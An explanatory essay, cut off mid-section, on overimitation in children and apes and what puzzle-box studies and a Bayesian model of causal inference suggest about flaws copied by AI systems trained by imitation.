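# Why capable learners copy flawed demonstrations, and what this means for AI trained by imitation

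## Overimitation, flawed demonstrations and machines trained by imitation

Overimitation is the copying of actions that the learner can see are useless. In the usual experiment, an adult taps the top of a clear plastic box with a stick, which does nothing, and then opens a door in the front and takes out a toy. Children of three or four who watch this usually tap the top too, while young chimpanzees mostly go straight to the door. Psychologists have studied the behaviour systematically since 2005 and still disagree about why children do it.

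Machines can also learn useless or mistaken behaviour by imitation. Developers train many AI systems to reproduce human writing and behaviour, which include many mistakes. Several researchers have compared these systems with the children in the experiments. How far the comparison holds depends on what each learner copies and whether it could have recognised the flaws.

### Imitation, emulation and overimitation

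A demonstration is any behaviour that a learner observes and learns from. It can be a series of actions on an object, a text, or a worked example that a user types into a chatbot. Some demonstrations come with a pedagogical cue, a signal that the demonstrator means to teach, such as eye contact or the words "I'll show you how it works".

Horner and Whiten (2005) distinguished emulation from imitation in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, the first study to compare the two species on a clear box. A learner who emulates reproduces the result of a demonstration by whatever means she prefers, while one who imitates reproduces the form of the demonstrator's actions. Someone who has watched a neighbour crack a walnut with a stone emulates if she uses a hammer at home, and imitates if she looks for a similar stone and grips it in the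 same way. Emulation requires some grasp of cause and effect, because the learner has to work out for herself how to get the result, whereas an imitator only has to copy the actions well enough.

Both can end with an open box, so researchers need a way to tell them apart. The standard tool is the "two-action task", which Dawson and Foss introduced in 1965. The experimenter builds a task with two workable solutions, shows one to half of the subjects and the other to the rest, and checks whether each group favours the solution it saw. Horner and Whiten built this into their box, where subjects could push or drag a bolt on the top and lift or slide the door.

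Researchers define emulation and imitation differently. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024), a survey of social learning in AI, uses "emulation" for copying that reproduces actions and outcomes without modelling the intention behind them, and reserves "true imitation" for copying that includes the intention. A language model may well be an emulator by that definition, but it imitates by Horner and Whiten's, which is more common in research on puzzle boxes.

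Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) named overimitation in *The hidden structure of overimitation*. The fullest definition comes from *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues. They define it as the imitation of actions that are "perceivably causally unnecessary" for the goal of the sequence. Most researchers accept that the term applies only when the learner can perceive that the actions are unnecessary.

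This restriction excludes copying from an opaque box. Horner and Whiten used two identically built boxes, one clear and one opaque. In both, a barrier under the top hole kept the stick from reaching the food. Subjects could see the stick hit the barrier only in the clear box, so with the opaque box they could not tell which of the adult's actions released the food. Causal opacity is this condition, in which a learner cannot see which parts of a procedure produce its result. Copying everything is then sensible, and chimpanzees tended to do it too. Hoehl and colleagues class such copying as learning about how an object works.

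Carl Zimmer described a clear case of the other kind in The New York Times (2005). His daughter Charlotte, a preschooler, took part in a study at Yale. She first received a clear box with a toy turtle inside, without any demonstration, and she ripped off the front at its Velcro tabs and grabbed the turtle. At a later session, an adult slid a bolt and tapped the box before opening the door, and Charlotte copied every needless step, although she had already shown that she could get a turtle out without them. After watching the adult, she may have come to believe the steps were necessary, as one of the main explanations of overimitation holds. Her copying would still count as overimitation, because the definition requires only that the steps were visibly useless.

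Even that can be hard to establish, because a child can see inside a transparent box and still not understand how it works. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, point out that children misjudge which actions matter even on very simple objects, so some apparent overimitation may be ordinary learning about the object. *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* (2018) raises the same difficulty for dogs, since a step that is obviously pointless to the experimenter may not be to the dog. Hoehl and colleagues add that a child who has grown up with remote controls might reasonably suspect that a bolt on the outside of a box affects the toy inside. Researchers usually guard against this by giving a comparison group the box without a demonstration. If those children rarely touch the useless parts, the box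 itself is probably not what confuses the others.

A language model might copy a pointless line of code from the examples it is given. If nothing it has learned distinguishes that line from the necessary ones, it is in a similar position to the chimpanzee with the opaque box. To call the copying overimitation, we would need evidence that the model could tell the difference, such as its identifying the line as pointless when a user asks.

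Some psychologists dislike the term "overimitation". Hoehl and colleagues report that Gardiner objected to it in 2014 because the children copy what they saw very exactly and do not go beyond it. Hoehl and colleagues keep the term for consistency, but stress that it does not imply the behaviour is harmful or stupid. How exact the copying appears also depends on how it is scored. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concers restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, note that under a common yes-or-no scheme, a child who taps once and a child who taps five times get the same score, even if the adult tapped three times. Figures from different laboratories are therefore not always comparable.

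### Four ways in which a demonstration can be flawed

A demonstration may contain a useless step. In one warm-up task that Lyons and colleagues gave to children, the experimenter tapped a plastic jar with a feather, which did not help open it, and then unscrewed the lid.

Using an inefficient method is a different flaw from including an unnecessary action. Hoehl and colleagues cite a well-known experiment with infants in which an adult operated an apparatus with her head instead of her hands. Using the head works, so a learner cannot improve the method just by omitting that action and must replace it with a better one. Hoehl and colleagues therefore distinguish such cases from overimitation and use "faithful imitation" as an umbrella term for both.

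A demonstration that ends in a wrong answer fails to reach its goal. A pupil who forgets to carry the ten might write that 18 plus 17 is 25, and anyone who learns the sum from that page learns something false. Puzzle-box studies almost never contain this flaw. The adult gets the toy out every time, so the child has evidence that the whole sequence works, including the tapping. A reader of the pupil's page has no evidence that the method works and no sign that anything went wrong.

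Finally, systematic bias is a pattern across many demonstrations. Each may look sound on its own, so the bias can't be found by inspecting just one. The writer Brian Christian gives the example of a company that wants to hire a more diverse group of engineers than it did in the 1990s, but screens applications with a tool trained on its hiring decisions from those years. By default, the tool will reproduce the old pattern.

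These distinctions matter because a learner may copy one flaw and correct another. In a study by Lyons and colleagues, children watched an adult needlessly turn a wire cage by an awkward handle. Of the children who copied the turning, 78% chose an easier grip. But Hoehl and colleagues cite a study by Yu and Kushnir in which children who copied more useless steps also tended to copy more inefficient methods, which suggests that the two have related causes. The link to copying wrong answers looks weaker, since young children often discard a demonstrator's failed attempts and evident mistakes.

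Nearly all the evidence on overimitation concerns useless steps. Marin and colleagues report that the vast majority of studies use a puzzle box, typically with a demonstrator who makes a few pointless taps before opening a flap. People who worry about AI systems worry mostly about wrong answers and systematic bias. The experiments on children may still be informative about those flaws, but showing this takes an argument beyond the fact that both cases are called "imitation".

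When a learner has many demonstrators, their errors can be independent or shared. Independent errors differ from one demonstrator to another, as when thirty pupils make thirty different slips in the same sum. Shared errors are mistakes that most demonstrators make, such as a popular misconception. A learner that adopts the most common answer will avoid many independent errors but keep the shared ones.

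### How a machine learns by imitation

An imitation-trained AI is a system trained, at least in part, to reproduce recorded human behaviour or text. The best-known examples are language models, which take a stretch of text and assign a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts.

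Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model processes an enormous body of existing text, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token at each point more probable. The resulting model continues text rather than necessarily answering questions. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on the later stages of training, explains that a freshly pretrained model given a quiz question about the French capital may respond with more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because quiz questions often come in lists. Hillier and colleagues regard this prediction of human text as arguably a form of imitative learning. However, the text is no longer purely human. According to Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5*, a 2026 model, the training data combined public material from the internet and other datasets with synthetic data.

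A trained model can also pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, the text that a user gives it. If the prompt lists three English words with their French translations and ends with a fourth English word, the model will probably translate that one into French too. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's parameters or carry over to the next conversation.

Behavioural cloning applies prediction to actions. The developer records the situations a demonstrator faced and what the demonstrator did in each, then trains a system to output the same action in the same situation. In the early 1990s Dean Pomerleau, then a student at Carnegie Mellon University, used this approach to teach a vehicle to steer. A small neural network received a picture of the road, about 30 by 30 pixels, and learned to turn the wheel as a human driver had when the road looked similar. The network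 steered for two hours on the highway between Pittsburgh and Lake Erie without Pomerleau having to intervene, but it did not control the accelerator or the brakes.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To turn a model that continues text into an assistant, developers typically collect instructions with good responses and train the model to produce those responses, again by making the demonstrator's next token more probable. Verma describes fine-tuning a model on thousands of records in which an expert searched the web, judged the results inadequate, searched again and only then answered. The model learned to write tidy queries and confident answers, but on a real question it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. The demonstrations were good and the model left out a useful step, so the failure is close to the reverse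 of overimitation. Verma's explanation is that the model had learned what searching looks like but not when a second search is worthwhile. This is one account of one system, but it shows how a learner can reproduce the form of a demonstration without the reason behind it.

Current language models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts of its own at a task, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the better attempts more probable. In some cases the score comes from a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, so human misjudgements can still affect the training. In others a program checks the answer, for example by running tests on a piece of code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained in a now common order, with fine-tuning on demonstrations followed by a final stage of reinforcement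 learning on tasks that a program can check. Imitation is thus only part of how such a model is trained, though a substantial part. In Verma's small-scale runs, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened abilities that the model already had.

### Where the two fields have met

Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) brought the research on children to a wide readership interested in AI. In an interview on episode #92 of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), he discussed overimitation as one way imitation can go wrong, alongside the difficulties of self-driving cars that copy human drivers. He thought the children were not foolish, because they notice that the adult is showing them the useless step on purpose and infer that there must be a reason for it.

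If that reading is right, the parallel with machines is harder to draw. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, call language models "imitation engines" and mention overimitation, but they emphasize how children and models differ. They argue that children's copying depends from an early age on what they think the demonstrator's goal is and on their understanding of causes, whereas a model's imitation can be viewed as mapping one pattern to another. Hillier and colleagues add that a language model in training lacks the social setting in which a child learns. It is also trained on far more language. They put the training text of GPT-3, a model from 2020, at over 200 billion tokens, against roughly 100 million words for an average twelve-year-old.

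Others have borrowed the psychologists' methods. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) uses the clear and opaque boxes to argue that artificial agents need causal information to do more than copy. An agent that has learned to fetch water by repeating an expert's walk will fail when it can reach the water only by climbing. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) reports what was apparently the first use of the two-action task on artificial agents. In a simulated world, an expert visited a series of goals in one of two equally good directions. Across 1,000 trials, the learning agent went in the expert's direction in every cycle it completed. This is good evidence of imitation in Horner and Whiten's sense, but not of overimitation, because neither direction contained a useless step the agent could have left out.

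## What children and apes copy from a puzzle box

Horner and Whiten worked with twelve wild-born chimpanzees, between two and six years old, at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Lake Victoria, Uganda. An experimenter played with or groomed each chimpanzee for about five minutes, then used an aluminium stick to show it how to get food out of a box on a bench. The chimpanzee usually watched from beside her or from her lap.

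A bolt covered the useless hole in the top of the box, and a small door covered the hole in the front that led to the food. The experimenter hit the bolt three times, removed it and pushed the stick into the top hole until it struck the barrier. She then opened the door, put the stick into the front hole and pulled out the food.

Each chimpanzee saw the demonstration three times before its first attempt, and once more before each of two further attempts. After a 20 to 30 minute break, it repeated the procedure with the second box. Six chimpanzees began with the opaque box and six with the clear one. In both boxes the food lay in a black tube, wrapped in black plastic, so a chimpanzee could not solve even the clear box by looking for the food and reaching towards it.

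Horner and Whiten measured what share of each chimpanzee's stick insertions went into the useless hole. Among chimpanzees given the opaque box first, the median share was 59% with that box and 6% with the clear one. Practice does not explain the drop, because chimpanzees that started with the clear box had a median of 0% on it. The difference also appeared on the first attempt, before a chimpanzee could have learned by trial and error what worked.

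The chimpanzees could copy details. Those that had seen the experimenter lift the door lifted it in a median of 96% of cases, compared with 33% for those that had seen her slide it. But they did not copy how she removed the bolt, and most discovered that they could slip the stick through a gap behind it.

### What the chimpanzees understood

This interpretation assumes that the chimpanzees could understand what they saw through the clear walls. Horner and Whiten tested the assumption a week later. In one test, each chimpanzee chose between two rakes, only one of which would touch a piece of food when pulled. The median score was 80% correct over ten trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In the other, the chimpanzees chose between two rakes in front of transparent boxes, and a clear panel blocked the way to one of the two pieces of banana. The median score was 75% over eight trials,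 and three chimpanzees made no mistakes.

The chimpanzees' scores did not improve during either test, which suggests that they already knew that a tool must touch the food and that a clear barrier prevents this. They may have known it only as a rule of thumb, but that would be enough to see that poking the top of the clear box was pointless.

The chimpanzees that started with the clear box put only 8% of their insertions into the top of the opaque one, although they could no longer see the barrier. Horner and Whiten suggest that the chimpanzees carried over what they had learned, since the two boxes looked alike apart from the walls. A simpler explanation is that most of them had already got food through the front hole and may just have stuck with a method that worked. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the result comes from six animals. Either way, chimpanzees that already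 had a good method largely ignored the useless part of a new demonstration.

### The same boxes with children

The children were sixteen three- and four-year-olds from nurseries in St Andrews and Dundee. The boxes and the order of events were the same, but the children received stickers instead of food. The experimenter made one other important change because children in a pilot study had told her they thought the game was about copying her, and were eager to show how well they could do it. In the main study, she told each child to do whatever was necessary to get the sticker, explained that she would not be able to see, and left the room while a hidden camera recorded what happened.

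The children copied the useless actions anyway, whichever box they had:

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

*Median share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole, from Horner and Whiten.*

A share of 75% means three insertions into the useless hole for every one into the useful hole. None of the differences between the children's figures was statistically significant. The children also copied almost perfectly how the experimenter removed the bolt and opened the door.

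The children worked alone and had spoken instructions, while the chimpanzees had the experimenter in the room. Being alone is unlikely to explain why the children copied more, because it should have reduced any pressure on them to copy. In pilot work, children also copied when the demonstrator was a glove puppet, and when Horner and Whiten left off the bolt and door to make the task easier.

### Gestures in place of sticks

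In *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?*, Clay and Tennie (2018) pointed out a weakness in the stick task. The chimpanzees already knew how to use sticks, so an animal that poked the top hole might have learned only where to poke, without copying any movement. Clay and Tennie designed a test in which the useless actions were hand gestures.

An adult faced the participant with a small wooden box, made two gestures, then opened it to reveal a reward. One group saw her rub the top of the box with the back of her hand and then rotate her wrist in the air beside it. Another saw her trace a cross on the lid with a finger and then trace the groove around the box. After three demonstrations, the participant received an identical-looking box that did not open. Clay and Tennie wanted participants to have time to try the gestures after their usual methods failed.

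Researchers recruited 77 children aged three to five at a science museum in Birmingham. Five refused to take part, 53 saw the gestures, and 19 saw the box opened without them. Of the 53, 42 (about 80%) copied at least one gesture, while none of the 19 made any. The children who copied made the gestures before they tried to open the box, so the fact that it was locked does not explain the copying.

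None of the 46 bonobos at a sanctuary near Kinshasa copied a gesture. They bit, pounded, kicked and shook the box, and ten of them handed it back to the experimenter. If one bonobo in ten were inclined to copy, the chance of seeing no copying among 46 would be below 1%.

The difference in behaviour is clear, but its cause is less so. Clay and Tennie leave open whether the bonobos were unable or unwilling to copy the gestures. An ape that cannot reproduce an unfamiliar hand movement will leave it out even if it doesn't realise the movement is useless. Horner and Whiten's smaller study is more informative, because the same chimpanzees that poked the top of the opaque box mostly stopped when they could see that poking achieved nothing.

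### How copying changes with age

With clear boxes like Horner and Whiten's, people overimitate more as they get older, even though they also learn more about how things work. Hoehl and colleagues report that 23-month-olds copied almost none of the useless actions. Copying rose sharply before the preschool years and more gradually between three and six, and adults copied nearly everything.

The trend does not hold for every task. When researchers added useless steps to a familiar routine, such as making a sandwich, five-year-olds copied fewer of them than three-year-olds did. The researchers attributed this to the younger children having trouble keeping track of how each step served the goal. If so, the younger children copied the extra steps for a different reason than children at a puzzle box do.

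Upbringing also affects how much children copy. Nielsen and Tomaselli (2010), in *Overimitation in Kalahari Bushman Children and the Origins of Human Cultural Cognition*, found similar copying in children from remote Bushman communities and from a large industrialized city. Berl and Hewlett (2015) thought this evidence was inconclusive, because the non-Western groups in such studies had a long history of contact with Western cultures. They studied two groups in the Congo Basin for *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*. Aka hunter-gatherer children between four and seven copied very little, about as much as Western two-year-olds. Children of the neighbouring Ngandu, who are farmers, copied considerably more, and Aka adults copied as much as Western adults. Overimitation may well develop in people everywhere, but it does not appear at the same age everywhere.

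### Does it happen outside the laboratory?

Hoehl and colleagues suggest several reasons why children might copy more in an experiment than in everyday life. Children may want to do well, or to show that they were paying attention. They may think a playful adult with an unfamiliar toy is teaching them a game with rules, and nothing bad happens if they waste a few seconds tapping a box. In one study that Hoehl and colleagues review, children passed useless actions on to other children more faithfully when an adult had introduced the actions playfully.

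In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) tried to remove the experimental setting altogether. They placed a clear puzzle box among the games in a visitor area at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, a researcher posing as another visitor removed a bolt from the top, poked the useless hole several times, and then fished a note out of the front with a magnetic stick. She laughed at the note, put everything back and walked on. She did not address the visitor and performed the sequence only once. A second researcher secretly watched what the visitor did next.

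Of the 100 people who had seen the performance, 84 carried out all or part of the useless sequence, compared with 18 of the 121 visitors who had not seen it. Seventy-eight of the 84 copiers removed the bolt the way they had just seen, although another way worked equally well. Adults copied about as much as children did. This is consistent with the age trend, because the youngest visitors were four, and copying is already common at that age.

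The study has some weaknesses. Whiten and colleagues recorded only people who got the note out. They also did not assign everyone at random, because visitors who reached the box before the performance began went into the comparison group. Neither weakness seems likely to explain the difference between 84% and 15%. A more serious limit is that the box still looked like a game. The study shows that people overimitate when they don't know they are being tested, but not how often they do it when time or money is at stake.

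Another experiment suggests that adults can drop the habit very quickly. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012), in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*, had 31 students watch four demonstrations, three with five useless actions each and one with none. On their own turn, students who had watched four different people performed an average of 3.2 useless actions, and those who had watched two people performed 2.4. An experimenter then implied that the session was over and asked each student, as a small favour, to check whether a second, nearly identical box held a reward. The averages fell to 0.5 and 0.1 respectively.

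These students evidently knew that the extra actions were unnecessary. Their behaviour looks very different from the zoo visitors', but they had also seen someone succeed without the useless steps, whereas the visitors had seen one person open the box in one way. Being asked to check for a reward is also slightly different from being asked to take a turn. The results are compatible if adults copy an unfamiliar procedure when they have no other information, and continue to copy it in front of others even when they know a shorter one.

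The evidence is mixed on whether children keep copying once an experiment has supposedly ended. Hoehl and colleagues cite one study in which three- to five-year-olds continued, and another in which children of similar ages mostly stopped. Overimitation is therefore not just a product of the laboratory, though the rates measured there are probably higher than those in daily life.

### Do only humans overimitate?

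Researchers also looked for overimitation in captive orangutans and did not find it. The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* disputes several supposed differences between humans and other apes, but treats overimitation as the most convincing one. However, a negative result is only informative if the test could have detected the behaviour, and critics have raised several objections to the ape studies.

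One possible explanation for the difference between apes and children is that apes might copy another ape more readily than a human. This can't be the whole explanation, since Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees copied a human's useless actions on the opaque box. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2012) tested this in *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*. They trained a chimpanzee to perform certain actions and rewarded it while others watched. Only one observer copied even the familiar actions, and none copied a new one. Clay and Tennie also cite a review of 23 comparisons between chimpanzees and humans, in which human demonstrators did not seem to explain the differences.

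The original study's small samples are a fair criticism, as it tested only six chimpanzees with each order of boxes. The bonobo study largely addresses this problem for hand gestures, but less so for useless actions with tools, which apes may find easier to copy.

Allen and Andrews (2024) make a deeper criticism in *How not to find over-imitation in animals*. They argue that overimitation serves to teach a learner its group's norms, so the learner should be selective about whom it copies. If so, an ape's failure to copy a human experimenter's pointless gesture is weak evidence about what it would copy from a member of its own group. They conclude that some primates and canids may be capable of overimitation. The dog study mentioned earlier is relevant because each dog's own caregiver was the demonstrator, and some of the dogs did copy a useless action.

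The argument depends on a disputed view of what overimitation is for. It also does not easily explain why the zoo visitors copied a stranger after a single glimpse. Still, it identifies a real gap in the evidence. As Clay and Tennie acknowledge, apes with extensive training or a human upbringing sometimes copy actions that other apes do not, so social experience clearly makes some difference.

### Grass in the ears

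Chimpanzees do pick up pointless habits from one another. van Leeuwen, Bryon and colleagues (2025) describe two of them in *Chimpanzees socially learn non-instrumental behaviour from conspecifics*. In August 2023 Juma, a male in a group of eight at the Chimfunshi sanctuary in Zambia, put grass in his ear and left it hanging there. Four others did the same within a week. Later that month Juma began to wear grass in his rectum, and five others did so within six weeks.

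The sanctuary had 136 chimpanzees in seven other groups. In about 1,100 hours of observation, van Leeuwen and colleagues saw only two of them wearing grass in their ears, and none wearing it in their rectums. Those two belonged to a group in which a female named Julie had started an earlier fashion for wearing grass in the ear. That fashion was first observed in 2010 and continued after she died.

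A statistical model that allowed for social learning fitted the spread of both habits far better than one in which each animal discovered them alone. The model used only data on which chimpanzees lived together, so it can't show who learned from whom. The whole group might also have been treating a shared ailment, but neither the researchers nor the veterinary staff saw signs of one. How the chimpanzees learned is unknown. They may have imitated Juma's movements, or seeing him may have prompted them to play with grass in a similar way.

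Chimpanzees that copy each other in putting grass in their ears are not overimitating, because overimitation requires a goal that the copied step visibly fails to serve. As far as anyone could tell, these chimpanzees were not trying to obtain anything, so copying did not make them less efficient. The nearest human equivalent is probably a fashion in clothes. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that such habits might strengthen social bonds, or that well-fed sanctuary animals simply have time for them, but they have not shown either.

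The grass habits count against the idea that apes copy only what helps them get food. They also make Allen and Andrews's criticism harder to dismiss, because these chimpanzees learned from companions they lived with every day. A fairer test of whether chimpanzees overimitate would let them watch a companion poke the useless hole of a clear box before taking food from the front.

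## Copying as inference about hidden causes

One explanation of overimitation starts from the fact that people rarely do things for no reason. When an adult who seems to know what she is doing taps the top of a box, the tap is some evidence that tapping helps, even if a child can't see how. Someone who watches a neighbour hold down a button on a boiler for ten seconds before relighting it would probably do the same. On this view, a child at a clear puzzle box considers both what she can see of the mechanism and what the adult chose to do, and sometimes gives more weight to the adult's choice. Researchers who take this view disagree about whether children do so automatically or weigh the evidence.

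### Automatic causal encoding

Lyons, Young and Keil proposed the automatic version in *The hidden structure of overimitation*. They argued that a child who watches an adult handle an unfamiliar object records every deliberate action as a cause of the result. This is usually helpful, since children grow up among tools whose workings they cannot see. But if some of the actions are useless, the child wrongly believes they are needed to work the object, so she copies them.

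Researchers can test this "automatic causal encoding" by giving children a good reason to stop copying. Those who copy out of habit or to please an adult should stop, but those with a false belief about the box should continue because they don't know which actions to leave out.

Lyons and colleagues therefore tried hard to discourage copying. Sixty-three children aged three to five first watched an experimenter take toy dinosaurs out of eight familiar containers, including the jar that he tapped with a feather. He asked which of his actions had been necessary and which silly, and praised the children for spotting the silly ones. He then used both useful and useless actions to get a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent object. He told each child to get the turtle out however they wanted, and left the room.

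The children still performed the useless actions far more often than 62 others who had the same training but never saw anyone open the objects. Their odds of performing a useless action were 147 times higher on one object and 5 times higher on another. Children who did best in the training copied as much as those who struggled with it, so the copying was not simply due to misunderstanding the training.

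The experimenter next told each child that the study was over and handed out a prize. He then pretended to remember that his assistant sometimes forgot to put the turtles back, said he was in a rush to prepare for the next child, and asked the child to help him check. Children copied less on one of the three objects, but they still operated its useless part four times as often as children who had seen no demonstration. The change on the other two objects was not statistically significant.

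The experimenter directly warned another 29 children. He reminded them of the feather, said that he "might do something that's silly and extra", and told them to do only what was necessary. Their rate of copying did not differ significantly from that of unwarned children. These comparisons involved only about 30 to 50 children each, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect of hurry or warnings. Still, copying remained common in conditions that should have nearly eliminated it if children copied only to please.

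If children copy an action because they believe it causes the result, they should stop when it could not possibly do so. Even three-month-olds react with surprise when one object appears to affect another without touching it. In their last experiment, Lyons and colleagues tested this prediction using a container in two halves with a removable connector. The experimenter performed a useless action on one half and then took the turtle out of the other. Children who saw the halves joined often copied the useless action, but those who saw them apart did not perform it significantly more often than children who had watched no one.

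This is difficult to explain if children simply enjoy copying, because the adult's actions were the same in both cases. But the result comes from 29 children and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). It also fits poorly with the bonobo study described earlier, in which most children copied at least one hand gesture that could hardly have been part of a mechanism.

Another weakness is that Lyons and colleagues inferred the children's false beliefs from their actions. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, researchers asked children directly, and those who had copied a needless step on a familiar object rated the step as sillier than those who had not. So at least some children copy actions that they do not believe are necessary.

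### Copy all, refine later

Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a looser version of the idea, in which the learner assumes that all the actions are somehow relevant and copies them at first, but may refine the procedure later. This version does not require a firm false belief. A child taps the box because she does not yet know whether tapping matters, and stops once she learns from experience that it doesn't.

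The two versions make the same prediction about a child's first attempt at an unfamiliar box, but differ on what happens afterwards. Whiten and colleagues point out that automatic encoding leaves little room for flexibility, whereas "copy all, refine later" implies that mistakes will gradually disappear. Their study of zoo visitors can't distinguish between the two, because it recorded what people did after a single demonstration.

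Refinement is also difficult because a child who taps every time gets the toy every time, so she can't learn from practice alone that tapping is useless. To find out, she has to forget the tap, experiment without it, or watch somebody who leaves it out.

### A model of the inference

In *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) worked out what a learner should conclude from several differing demonstrations. In their example, someone wipes her hands before opening a jar of peanut butter. An observer who sees this once might think wiping is part of making a sandwich. After watching her make a few more, he may notice that she always turns the lid but only sometimes wipes her hands.

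The model is Bayesian, meaning the learner starts with a degree of belief in each possible explanation and updates it as evidence arrives. Suppose an adult performs actions A, B and C on a toy, and it plays music. The model's candidate causes are the whole sequence and each shorter sequence at its end, so here they are ABC, BC and C. A hypothesis, *h*, is a set of candidates, each of which is enough to start the music. Under the hypothesis {ABC, BC}, both of those sequences work but C alone does not.

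Before seeing any evidence, the learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability. The model builds this from the probability *pₐ* that a particular sequence *a* is a cause:

*pₐ* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × exp(−β(|*a*| − 2)))

Here |*a*| is the number of actions in the sequence. The prior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to the product of *pₐ* for each candidate it includes and (1 − *pₐ*) for each candidate it leaves out.

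The parameter *p* is the prior probability that a two-action sequence is a cause. A low value means the learner expects few ways of producing the effect. β controls how a sequence's length affects this probability. When β is above zero, longer sequences are more likely to be causes, which represents a belief that adults do not usually waste effort. With *p* = 0.1 and β = 1.4, the prior probability *pₐ* that a sequence is a cause is about 0.31 for three actions, 0.10 for two and 0.03 for one.

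The likelihood, *p*(*d*|*h*), is the probability of the observed data *d* if the hypothesis is true. In this model it is 1 if the hypothesis fits every demonstration and 0 if it conflicts with any of them. Bayes' rule then gives the learner's updated belief:

*p*(*h*|*d*) ∝ *p*(*d*|*h*) × *p*(*h*)

Finally, the learner has to act. If she knew the true hypothesis, she would pick one of its causes at random. Since she is unsure, her probability of choosing a sequence averages over the hypotheses, weighted by how much she believes each one:

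*p*(*a*|*d*) = Σ *p*(*a*|*h*) × *p*(*h*|*d*)

The term *p*(*a*|*h*) is 1 divided by the number of causes in *h*, or 0 if *a* is not among them.

### A worked example

Suppose ABC produces music and then DBC does too. There are four candidate causes, ABC, DBC, BC and C, so there are 16 possible sets of causes, including the empty set. Setting *p* = 0.5 and β = 0 makes all 16 equally likely at the start.

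The evidence rules out only three of them. The empty set cannot explain any music, and neither ABC alone nor DBC alone can explain why the other sequence worked. The remaining 13 are BC alone, C alone, all six pairs, all four sets of three, and the full set of four. Each now has a probability of 1/13.

BC appears alone once, in three pairs, in three sets of three and in the full set. Its share of the choices is 1 + 3 × ½ + 3 × ⅓ + ¼ = 3.75, and dividing by 13 gives 0.29. The same sum applies to C. ABC appears in just as many pairs and larger sets, but it does not survive alone, so its share is 2.75 and its probability is 0.21. DBC has the same probability as ABC. (Buchsbaum and colleagues print 0.28 for BC and C, apparently because they cut the figure off instead of rounding it.)

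The learner is therefore most likely to choose BC or C, although she has never seen anyone perform either by itself. If DBC had failed, she would have had to rule out DBC, BC and C, because any of them would have made that demonstration succeed. Only ABC would then remain, with a probability of 1.

The prior makes a considerable difference to the first case:

| Prior | ABC | DBC | BC | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
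| All sets equally likely (*p* = 0.5, β = 0) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Few causes, longer ones favoured (*p* = 0.1, β = 1.4) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

*Probability of choosing each sequence after ABC and DBC both succeed.*

With the second prior, the learner's most likely single choice is BC, but more than half the time she performs one of the full three-action sequences. She copies a first action that is probably unnecessary because she assumes adults tend to have reasons for what they do.

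### What children did with the same evidence

Buchsbaum and colleagues tested the model on 81 preschoolers with an average age of four and a half. An experimenter showed each child a toy, said that she did not know how to make it play music, and suggested trying some things. She gave five demonstrations of three actions each, such as knocking, stretching and rolling, and acted pleased or disappointed at the results. A hidden remote control produced the music.

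One group saw ABC succeed three times and two other sequences ending in C fail. A second group saw ABC, DBC and EBC succeed and two sequences without B before C fail, which suggests that success depends on BC. A third group saw the same actions as the second, but every sequence succeeded, which suggests that C alone is enough.

In a second experiment, another 27 children saw the same demonstrations that had pointed to BC. This time the adult said she was going to show them how the toy worked, and acted as though she expected each result.

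| Adult | Evidence points to | All three actions | B and C only | C only | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professes ignorance | ABC | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Professes ignorance | BC | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Professes ignorance | C | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Teaches | BC | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

*Number of children who produced each kind of sequence, from Buchsbaum and colleagues.*

When the adult claimed not to know how the toy worked, children were more likely to leave out actions that the evidence suggested were unnecessary. Seven children performed only B and C, a sequence they had never seen anyone perform on its own. When the adult was teaching, no child did this, although the evidence from the toy was identical.

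The researchers chose the values *p* = 0.1 and β = 1.4 to fit the first experiment, then used the same values to predict the second. The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.93 in the first experiment and 0.99 in the second. These figures are less impressive than they look, because they cover only a few proportions and leave out the children who did something else, who made up nearly half of the group the adult taught.

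The toy also differed from a clear puzzle box because the children could not see how it worked, so only the pattern of successes and failures could show them that the first action was unnecessary. Buchsbaum and colleagues call copying all three actions "a kind of overimitation", but it is closer to copying from an opaque box. The same explanation works for a clear box only if children do not entirely trust what they see of the mechanism.

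### Why a teacher's actions count for more

The model explains the effect of teaching by adding a term for how the adult chose what to show:

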